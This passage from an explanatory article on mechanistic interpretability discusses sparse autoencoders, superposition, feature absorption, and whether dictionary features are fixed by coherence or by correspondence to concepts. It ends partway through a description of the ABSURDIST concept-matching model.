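# Interpretability features: whether internal coherence or correspondence to concepts fixes them

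## Sparse dictionaries and the question of what makes a feature the right one

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Much of it works with *features*, which are roughly pieces of a network's internal state that stand for something, such as a language, a mood or a landmark. Since about 2023, a common tool for finding features in language models has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks the larger one's internal state into thousands or millions of candidate features. Each candidate then gets a name, usually that of a human concept. A well-known example is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that researchers at Anthropic found in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its activity, the model wrote more about the bridge, as Lee, Canby and colleagues recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

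Several different sets of features can fit the same internal state, so such demonstrations don't establish that the features were in the network all along. They may have been, but we still need a criterion for deciding which set, if any, is the right one.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token (a word or part of a word). A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. The dimension d may be 512 in a small research model and is in the thousands in large ones.

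Individual neurons, the entries in the list, are often a poor place to look for meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at directions, which combine many neurons. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

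The general idea is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where x is a text, f(x) the activations it produces, each a a fixed direction, and each z(x) a number for how strongly that feature is present. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The sum would contain a term for tennis, one for each player, one for events in England and one for decisive victories. Nearly all the other numbers would be zero, because the headline has nothing to do with cats or algebraic geometry.

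Researchers dispute how much of a network this describes. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Taken literally, the strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute but also hard to rely on, since finding one feature that is a direction is little evidence that the next one is. Even the word-vector arithmetic is less reliable than its reputation. One well-known set of vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

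### More features than dimensions

Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, and a language model deals with far more than a few thousand concepts. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

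Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false reading, called *interference*, of about 0.31 along each neighbour. The reading along the two far directions is about −0.81, which does no harm if the next step sets negative values to zero. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points exactly along the direction between them, with length 0.62. The resulting two numbers are the same as if the middle feature were active alone at strength 0.62. Superposition works only if such coincidences are rare, which is why *sparsity* (few features active on any one input) matters.

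Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one with a simple weighted sum. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With more complicated ways of reading the features, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. The claim that a feature is stored as a direction is therefore separate from the claim that it can be read along one, though people often conflate the two.

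None of this proves that large language models use superposition. The usual evidence for it is that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large stock. Then it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with an *encoder*, which turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature activities, and a *decoder*, which tries to rebuild x from z. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, these are

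$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction, and the matching entry of z is that direction's activity on the current input. A *dictionary feature* is a direction together with the inputs on which it is active, and the *dictionary* is the collection of all these features.

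The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which encourages most of them to be zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training will give up for that sparsity. Ideally the penalty would be on L0, the number of active features, but that count stays flat under small adjustments and so provides no useful gradient. The sum is used instead. Training could reduce the sum without switching off any features by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, so implementers usually fix the length of the directions at one. The penalty also lowers the activations of features that are clearly present.

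Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train without the sparsity penalty. Their *TopK* variant keeps the k largest feature activations, sets the rest to zero and minimizes reconstruction error alone, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of the features were "dead", meaning they hadn't fired in 10 million tokens.

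Neither version of the loss measures meaning or what the larger network later does with its activations, so a good score is weaker evidence than it looks that the dictionary has found the right features. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a direction for each one, yet it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) aptly describes the columns of the decoder as *candidate* feature directions.

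### Where the names come from

A dictionary feature is at first identified only by a number, such as feature 9463 in layer 18. A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to label by reading examples, so another language model writes the labels. Researchers first devised this method, called *automated labelling* or automated interpretability, for neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

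They took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the feature's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. A language model was given fragments on which the feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activity, token by token, on ten further fragments, five with high activity and five picked at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

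Later tests are more demanding. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies write feature descriptions and test each other's. Some of the test passages activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under test.

A label is a hypothesis that one model forms from a sample of texts and another checks on a second sample. It can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop"; the description "stop" still scored well, because the scoring rewarded catching true cases much more than avoiding false ones. A label can also be wrong about the kind of thing the feature tracks. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature in Llama 3.1 labelled "references to coffee" that fires on the token "coff", and hence on "coffin". Finally,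 a label can fit a feature's strongest examples but fail on paraphrases of them, which *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces to the cut-off in TopK dictionaries.

Another limit is that the labelling model receives only the inputs on which a feature fires, however much text is added. As Ronge and colleagues note, the description is independent of any effect the feature has on what the network does.

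### Dictionary feature, network variable, concept

The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this literature, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. A *dictionary feature* belongs to the SAE. A *concept* is a category or property in human thought or in the world, such as "coffee" or "begins with the letter a". A *network variable* is a quantity that the network itself computes and later uses.

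The last definition depends on what "uses" means. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a state carries from the use the system makes of it in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but that information needs a great deal of further processing. Other information may be easy to decode and still play no part in behaviour. Finding that activations carry information about a concept therefore does not yet show that the network has a variable for it.

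The board game Othello offers a clear case where the three differ. OthelloGPT is a small language model with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, it was trained on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves, without any picture of the board. A human would describe a position using the concepts of black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations as a weighted sum) to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes reached only about 75% accuracy. When the probes were trained instead to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose above 99%.

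They also tested whether the model uses the "mine" direction. They added the direction for a given square to the activations, to flip an opponent's disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.7 errors on average without the change and 0.1 with it. So "mine or yours" has a good claim to be a network variable. Colour has no such claim, at least as a direction, although a more flexible, non-linear probe recovers it with over 98% accuracy.

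*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists dictionary features for OthelloGPT that include "e-2 is own piece", which corresponds to the network variable, and "current move at a-4 flipping the piece above", which links a move to its consequence and is neither a colour nor an owner. Dictionaries can also miss features. A 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues cite, found only 9 of 180 board-state features with SAEs.

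If a labelling model were given examples of the "own piece" feature only from positions where Black is to move, it would label the feature "e-2 is black". That label would pass every test on those positions but would be wrong one move later, when White is to move.

This matters when features are said to match something "external", which could mean a variable outside the dictionary but inside the network, or a concept outside the network altogether. Garg and colleagues mean something like the second when they define a feature as a function of the text alone, such as whether it is a question or is about dogs, so that features can exist without any language model. A dictionary feature can match one without matching the other, as "own piece" matches the network's variable but not the player's concept of colour. A network variable may also have no corresponding human concept. Elhage and colleagues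 decline to define features as human-understandable properties for this reason, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

### The question and four answers

Intuitively, as Elhage and colleagues point out, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. But geometrically, either pair of directions works equally well, since each pair can be reconstructed from the other.

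Peng and colleagues give a more everyday version. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree standing alone, they would have to combine it with a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Most people will feel that "tree" is the better word. But is it better because the rest of the vocabulary works more smoothly with it, or because trees exist?

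Different sparse dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well, and there are four views on what, if anything, makes one set of features the right one. On the *coherence* account, features are right when together they rebuild the activations accurately from few parts and stand in stable, orderly relations to one another. On the *correspondence* account, they are right when they match something outside the dictionary, either a network variable or a concept. On the *use* account, they are right when the network's later computation depends on them. The fourth view is that *no decomposition is privileged*, and one dictionary is better than another only for some purpose.

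"Coherence" has a different, technical meaning in work on sparse dictionaries. The *mutual coherence* of a dictionary is the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. For the pentagon it is 0.81. Low mutual coherence keeps interference down and helps make a sparse decomposition unique, so in this literature it is good for a dictionary to be "incoherent". But a low value doesn't show that the directions have anything to do with a particular network. Garg and colleagues generate their nearly perpendicular directions at random. They also show that features with strongly overlapping directions can still be read perfectly if the probe for each feature is perpendicular to the directions of the others.

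## Why the same activations admit several sparse decompositions

Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, and a single dictionary may rebuild one activation vector in more than one way. A problem is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the features. Requiring sparsity rules out many alternative dictionaries but not all of them, and in one important case it favours the wrong answer.

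### What sparsity rules out

Write an activation vector as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z, the *code*, lists how active each feature is. For any invertible matrix R,

$$Dz = (DR^{-1})(Rz).$$

The right-hand side is a new dictionary and code that produce exactly the same activations. Without a sparsity requirement, every change of basis fits equally well, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose among them.

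Suppose the true directions are (1,0) and (0,1), and each input activates only one of them, so typical activations are (3,0) and (0,2). If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, its directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The rotated dictionary can reconstruct (3,0) exactly, but only with both features at strength 2.12, which raises the summed activity from 3 to 4.24. Reconstructing (0,2) requires a negative activity, which a standard SAE can't produce. Training with a sparsity penalty therefore favors the original directions.

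Whether the same activations admit several sparse decompositions depends on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features are active on every input, rotating them within their shared plane need not reduce reconstruction accuracy, and the rotated coordinates need not have stable meanings. Counting active features doesn't separate the two versions either, since both use two. The original axes can be distinguished only when examples tend to lie along one or the other.

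Some of the remaining freedom in choosing a decomposition is harmless. Features can come in any order, and a direction can be twice as long if its activity is half as large. The problems come from features that are related to each other.

### A parent and a child

In a simple example, a general feature (the parent) has direction (1,0), and a more specific feature (the child) has direction (0,1). The parent is active whenever the child is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use "starts with S" as the parent and the word "short" as the child. If each feature has strength 1 when present, the only activations are (0,0) when neither is present, (1,0) for other words starting with S, and (1,1) for "short".

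Three dictionaries rebuild all of these perfectly. Each contains the direction (1,0), so they differ only in the child's direction.

| Dictionary | How it writes (1,1) | Active features | Summed activity with unit-length directions | When the parent feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1(1,0) + 1(0,1) | 2 | 2 | on every word with S |
| Tilted | 2(1,0) + 1(−1,1) | 2 | 3.41 | on every word with S |
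| Merged | 1(1,1) | 1 | 1.41 | on every word with S except "short" |

The plain and tilted dictionaries have features that fire on the same inputs, so a labelling model given only those inputs would probably give corresponding features the same names. Steering with them would have different effects, though, because raising the child feature in the tilted dictionary pushes the activations along (−1,1), which adds "short" and removes "starts with S".

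The merged dictionary is the sparsest of the three and the only one without a feature for "starts with S". Its nearest candidate fires on "sand" and "seven" but not on "short", because the direction for "short" now includes the contribution of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

They prove that the standard training loss favours it. Their proof moves gradually from the plain dictionary to the merged one, using a number δ that runs from 0 to 1. The child's direction becomes the original child direction plus δ times the parent direction. The encoder's reading for the parent becomes the original reading minus δ times the child's. On "short", the parent feature then fires at strength 1 − δ, and reconstruction remains perfect throughout. If p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average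 summed activity is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.30 to 0.25 when a parent is present on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%. Absorption does not increase reconstruction error, so minimizing the training loss favors absorption.

The saving is smaller, but doesn't disappear, when all directions are fixed at length one, as implementers usually do. This stops the child's direction from growing longer as it absorbs the parent. On the child's cases, the summed activity is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A TopK autoencoder doesn't penalize this sum, but merging frees one of its k places for another feature.

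Chanin and colleagues confirmed the proof on artificial data. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with exactly four features of its own. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one feature occur only alongside another, at the same overall rate as before. The SAE merged that pair and still recovered the other two. (They also measured absorption in language models.)

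A lower training loss therefore does not always mean a truer dictionary. The artificial data meet every assumption of the linear picture, since their features are directions, perpendicular to one another and rarely active. Training still found a dictionary with a lower loss than the true one, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

### The general identity, and a disagreement about strength

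The example is a special case of an identity that Peng and colleagues give. Let a_p and a_c be the parent's and child's directions, and z_p and z_c their activities. For any number λ,

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the plain dictionary, setting it to 1 gives the tilted one, and setting it to −1 gives the merged one. Values between and beyond these give a continuum of other dictionaries.

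Because Peng and colleagues let a child feature be more active than its parent, they allow only values of λ that are zero or positive, which excludes absorption. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 3, then λ = −1 would give the parent feature an activity of −2, which a standard SAE can't represent. When λ isn't negative, both features still fire on exactly the same inputs, so there is no ambiguity about when each one fires, although their directions remain ambiguous.

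Chanin and colleagues' proof, by contrast, gives both features strength 1. So the disagreement is about whether a specific feature in a real network is ever stronger than the general one it implies. If it is, merging reduces reconstruction accuracy, and training has to trade that loss off against sparsity; otherwise, the merged dictionary stays exact.

A variation on the toy experiment suggests that the trade-off can still partly favour absorption. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 while keeping the child's fixed. When both had strength 1, the parent feature still fired on the child's cases, but only at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature did not fire at all. A researcher who looked only at the parent feature's strongest examples would not notice the absorption.

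The decomposition also depends on the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues imagine a "pet" feature with "dog" and "cat" as its children. A dictionary with only one feature for this family will learn a blend that fires on all pets. With two features, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can learn the parent and both children, up to the freedom in the identity above. The middle case is an example of *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with narrower ones.

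The two-feature solution also has the lower L0, since it describes each pet with one active feature, while the three-feature solution needs two. If every dog and every cat came with the same fixed strengths, the smaller dictionary would rebuild the data perfectly and be better on every measure in the loss. The larger dictionary has an advantage when those strengths vary. If a text can be strongly about pets and only weakly about dogs, or the reverse, a single "pet plus dog" direction can't rebuild both cases.

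### Uniqueness when the dictionary is known

So far the dictionary itself has been in doubt. An easier question, with a much older literature, is whether an activation vector has only one code with the fewest active features when the correct directions are already known.

Whether an activation vector has a unique sparsest code depends on the *spark* of the dictionary, which is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a code with fewer active features than half the spark is always the unique sparsest one. If two different codes rebuild the same vector, their difference is a combination of directions that adds up to zero. Such a combination must involve at least as many directions as the spark, so the two codes together have at least that many active features. If one code has fewer than half the spark, the other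 must have more than half.

The pentagon from the toy model shows how the sparsest code can be wrong when the guarantee doesn't apply. Any three of its directions are linearly dependent, so its spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. When two non-neighbouring features are active together, the sparsest code is unique but contains only the feature between them, which was not active.

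Spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary. Mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, is easy. *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) states the classical condition in terms of it. If μ is the mutual coherence, a code with k active features is the unique sparsest one whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

How small can μ be? With more directions than dimensions it can't be zero, and the *Welch bound* sets a floor. For m unit-length directions in d dimensions,

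$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

The expression under the root is the smallest possible average of the squared overlaps, and the largest overlap can't be below the average.

For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the floor on μ is √(3100 / 319,900), or about 0.098. This means 1/μ is at most 10.2, so k must be below 5.6. The guarantee therefore covers at most 5 active features, even for an ideally spaced dictionary. Adding more directions hardly changes this limit, because the floor approaches 1/√d. Adding dimensions raises it slowly, in proportion to the square root of d.

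SAEs in practice operate well outside this range. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses dictionaries of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 features active at a time. The same arithmetic gives a limit of 15, and that assumes ideal spacing, which trained dictionaries don't have. The paper cites earlier work which found that they often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because a feature can't go negative and a second one is needed to represent its opposite. If a pair is exactly opposite, its overlap is 1 once the sign is ignored, so mutual coherence is 1 and the guarantee doesn't cover even one active feature.

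Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, found that feature directions don't become more orthogonal unless training encourages it. They fine-tuned SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap between directions. Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as they strengthened it, while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly. They adapted the language model to each dictionary, so the result doesn't show that several dictionaries can fit one fixed set of activations. But it suggests that good performance does little to constrain a dictionary's geometry.

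None of this proves that SAE codes are ambiguous, because the mutual coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. It is also very conservative, since it depends only on the most closely aligned pair of directions in the dictionary. Directions drawn at random in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, the maximum, so codes with up to 50 active features are unique.

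That second figure is too optimistic, because spark counts a set of directions as independent even if they are nearly dependent, and SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. Two codes whose reconstructions differ by less than the reconstruction error are ambiguous in practice.

### One dictionary, different codes

Fixing a dictionary's directions does not determine when each feature is active. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder limited to k active features has an alternative. This is another continuous encoder that is equally sparse and reconstructs the data just as accurately, but activates different features on some inputs.

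The proof builds such a dictionary by putting two pairs of directions in the same plane. The first pair is (1,0) and (0,1), and the second lies between them, for example at (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (1,1) is the sum of the first pair with each direction at strength 1, and also the sum of the second pair with each at strength about 0.75. Both decompositions are exact and use two features each, but they share none, so a researcher reading the feature labels would get two unrelated descriptions of the same activation vector.

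The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs resemble them, and Nelson and colleagues note that the phenomenon is well known in work on sparse codes. The construction also relies on codes that may be negative. In a standard SAE, where codes cannot be negative, the ambiguity remains only for inputs between the inner pair. An L1 penalty would break the tie for these inputs in favour of the inner pair, whose activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for the other pair. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has no mechanism for breaking the tie. The theorem does establish that direction-by-direction agreement between two dictionaries is not enough to show that they contain the same features.

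A stronger requirement on the dictionary removes the problem. The *restricted isometry property* demands that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below 1 (this δ has nothing to do with the one in the absorption proof). In words, a sparse combination of directions must have roughly the length that it would have if the directions were perpendicular. No sparse combination can nearly cancel out. If two codes with k active features each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k active features and a length of zero after decoding, which the left-hand inequality forbids unless the codes are identical. Small errors do only limited damage, which is what spark couldn't promise.

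The restricted isometry condition is hard to check because, with 4,096 features and 40 active, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active features. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an *approximate* condition, which covers only combinations that the data produce. It pools the features active on either of two randomly chosen inputs and requires the inequality to hold for codes on that pooled set. Researchers can estimate how well a trained SAE meets this condition by sampling, but the resulting guarantee holds only for the kind of data on which the SAE was trained.

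They then prove a positive result about two SAEs trained on the same data. If both meet the approximate condition and have small reconstruction error, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, then the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

That last clause matters because the errors are not tiny. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length one, their SAEs had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak. The theorem holds with a stronger assumption, which they regard as mild.

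The assumption about combinations requires that, for every feature, two random inputs have some chance of sharing that feature and no other. The plain dictionary for "starts with S" and "short" fails this requirement, because two inputs that share "short" always share "starts with S" too. The merged dictionary can meet it, because its two features never fire together. So in a hierarchy, the theorem may guarantee uniqueness for the dictionary that misses the concept but not for the one that captures it.

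Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs. They call it a prerequisite for finding the true features, because two conflicting dictionaries can't both be correct. Agreement does seem necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since two runs can agree perfectly while both absorbing "starts with S" into "short".

### When sparse data single out individual features

The theorems above take the activations as given. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, instead ask why a trained network would represent the underlying variables of its data as directions.

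Zhou and Klindt assume that each input comes from a list of hidden variables, called *latents*, through an invertible but possibly very complicated process. The correct label for an input depends on n′ independent weighted sums of the latents. A network learns to predict the label without seeing the latents. They prove that if the network's layer has at least n′ dimensions and training reaches the best possible loss, the part of the activations that affects the output has the form Az, where z is the vector of latents and A is a fixed matrix. This part is therefore linear in the latents, even though the network could have represented them non-linearly. With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best solution is in general not linear.

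The theorem supports the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't yet single out any feature. It leaves the matrix A arbitrary, so the change-of-basis problem recurs and each neuron may respond to a mixture of latents.

Suppose at most k latents are active on any input, and the labels depend on the latents z only through a compressed summary A\*z, where A\* has spark greater than 2k. Zhou and Klindt show that the network's own matrix A then loses exactly the same information as A\* and has the same spark. Because this spark exceeds 2k, and two different k-sparse latent vectors differ in at most 2k places, A never maps them to the same activations. Each activation vector therefore has one k-sparse explanation in terms of the latents, even when there are more latents than dimensions.

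Under the theorem, the code is unique once A is known, but an SAE also has to learn the directions. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments on synthetic data, a sparse method trained with the true latents as targets recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. A method that had to learn the dictionary from activations alone did worse. The correlation between its features and the true latents was about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, and it declined notably as more became active.

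They also describe a case in which no dictionary is needed. If there are exactly as many neurons as latents, activations can't be negative, and the network minimizes their size, then under further assumptions about the data each neuron represents a single latent. Large language models don't meet these conditions because they have far more concepts than neurons.

All of these results assume that a true list of sparse latents exists. Zhou and Klindt identify this as the largest gap between their theory and real systems, and call it "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". The mathematics can show that a suitable method would find such a list if the data came from one, but not that the data did come from one.

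### What the data must contain

A unique dictionary requires data in which the features occur in different combinations, as well as sparse codes and well-spaced directions. The more these combinations vary, the more of the dictionary can be recovered.

If two features always occur together and their strengths keep a fixed ratio, the activations lie along one line, and the only direction to find is their sum. Sidewalk and tree, for example, would be merged into a single feature. If their strengths vary independently, the activations spread over the wedge between the two directions, and the original directions appear only at its edges, on inputs where one feature is almost absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always co-occur.

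If one feature sometimes occurs alone, as a parent does without its child, those inputs reveal its direction. The child's direction remains open, by the amount λ in the identity. Only when each feature sometimes occurs without the other do the data point to both. Peng and colleagues build this into their basic condition on the data, which requires that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed chance of being absent. For hierarchies they need a separate result, which recovers when the features fire but not their directions. (Their theorem that the full dictionary is unique asks for even more, since every combination of features must be possible.)

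More varied text can separate features that occur together only by accident in a data set. Descriptions of forests, for example, include trees without sidewalks. But more text can't separate features when one implies the other by definition. The word "short" always starts with "s", and a text about dogs is always about animals. In these cases, the choice among dictionaries has to depend on something other than the data.

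A penalty on overlap between directions, like the one Miller and colleagues use, would favour the plain dictionary in the worked example, because (0,1) is perpendicular to the parent while (−1,1) and (1,1) are not. That choice is correct only because the example's true directions are perpendicular by construction. Whether a language model represents "short" and "starts with S" as perpendicular directions needs separate evidence, since the penalty assumes that they are.

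## The coherence account: a feature is fixed by its relations to the others

We could judge each dictionary as a whole instead of checking its features one at a time. On the coherence account, a feature is right because of how it fits with the others. This idea is much older than neural networks, and philosophers of language have worked out the best arguments for it and the standard objections.

### Meaning as a position in a system

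The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that words get their meanings by contrast with one another. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, repeat his example of "mutton". The word doesn't cover living sheep, because English has "sheep" for those, and it doesn't cover cooked pig, because English has "pork". If English lost the word "mutton", speakers would use neighbouring words in its place. Goldstone and Rogosky call this view the *conceptual web*.

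The philosophical version is *conceptual role semantics*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes a form of it in which the meaning of an expression is its role in inference. Someone who understands "vixen" will infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. One argument for the view is that having a concept takes more than responding to the right things. A thermostat responds to temperature, but a person with the concept "red" also knows that red things are coloured and aren't blue. A "short-armed" version counts only relations within the language, while a "long-armed" version adds links to perception and action.

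These are theories of content, which explain what an expression means, while the *coherence theory of truth* explains what makes a statement true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, it holds that a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions, usually a set of beliefs. On the rival correspondence theory, objective features of the world make a proposition true. A philosopher can combine a conceptual-role theory of content with a correspondence theory of truth. "Vixen" may get its meaning from inferences even though "there is a vixen in the garden" is true only if there is a vixen in the garden.

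We can ask what a particular feature stands for, which is a question about content, and whether the dictionary containing it is the right one, which is more like a question about truth. The coherence account answers both by appealing to relations among features, but evidence for one answer isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### The best total system

The account starts from a sound observation, that what a dictionary feature fires on depends on the other features in the dictionary. In the "starts with S" example, whether the feature with direction (1,0) fired on "short" depended on the other feature. As with Saussure's "mutton", once another feature covers "short", the general feature covers only the remaining words. In a TopK autoencoder the dependence is explicit, because only the k features with the highest activations fire. So it makes little sense to ask whether (1,0), taken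 alone, is a correct feature.

On this view, a feature is right if it belongs to the best total system, judged by accuracy, sparsity, stability and order. A strict coherentist can accept absorption. If the merged dictionary is the best system, then "starts with S, except 'short'" is a right feature, and anyone who objects that it misses the real concept is relying on a standard from outside the dictionary.

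Which system is best can depend on the relative weight given to sparsity and order. The merged dictionary is sparser, but the plain one is arguably more orderly, because its feature for S works the same way on every word. The relations among the features don't determine the weighting, so somebody has to choose it, just as somebody has to set the sparsity penalty when training an SAE.

A more modest coherentist could treat coherence as a test of whether features are right, not as what makes them right. Philosophers have had the same argument about truth. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if coherence is our test of truth, truth itself must be coherence, since otherwise a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match reality. Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The test is fallible for dictionaries,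 because in the artificial data that Chanin and colleagues built, the features that had generated the data scored worse than a merged set.

### Matching concepts from similarities alone

The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed in 1991 that one could rename every entry in a huge knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, and still work out the original names from the connections between entries. They added that doing so would draw on knowledge of the world, which weakens the case that relations are enough to tell which concept is which.

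Goldstone and Rogosky tested a purer version with a small neural network called ABSURDIST, which is designed to match the concepts in one system to those in another. Its input is two tables, one for each system, that record how dissimilar each concept is to every other concept in the same system. The input includes no names for the concepts and no information about what they refer to.

For each possible pair, of concept q in A with concept x in B, the network keeps a match strength c between 0 and 1. All strengths start near 0.5. In each round the network computes

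$$N_{qx} = \alpha E_{qx} + \beta R_{qx} - \chi I_{qx}$$

and moves the strength towards 1 if N is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. E is outside evidence for the match, and setting α to 0 switches it off. I is the average strength of the rival matches, those that pair q with something other than x or x with something other than q. The important term is R, the support from relations:

$$R_{qx} = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\,c_{ry}$$

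where m and n are the sizes of the two systems and D is the distance between two concepts. The exponential is 1 when the distances are equal and shrinks quickly as they diverge. Multiplying by the strength of the match between r and y means that a similar distance counts for more if it leads to concepts that already seem to match.

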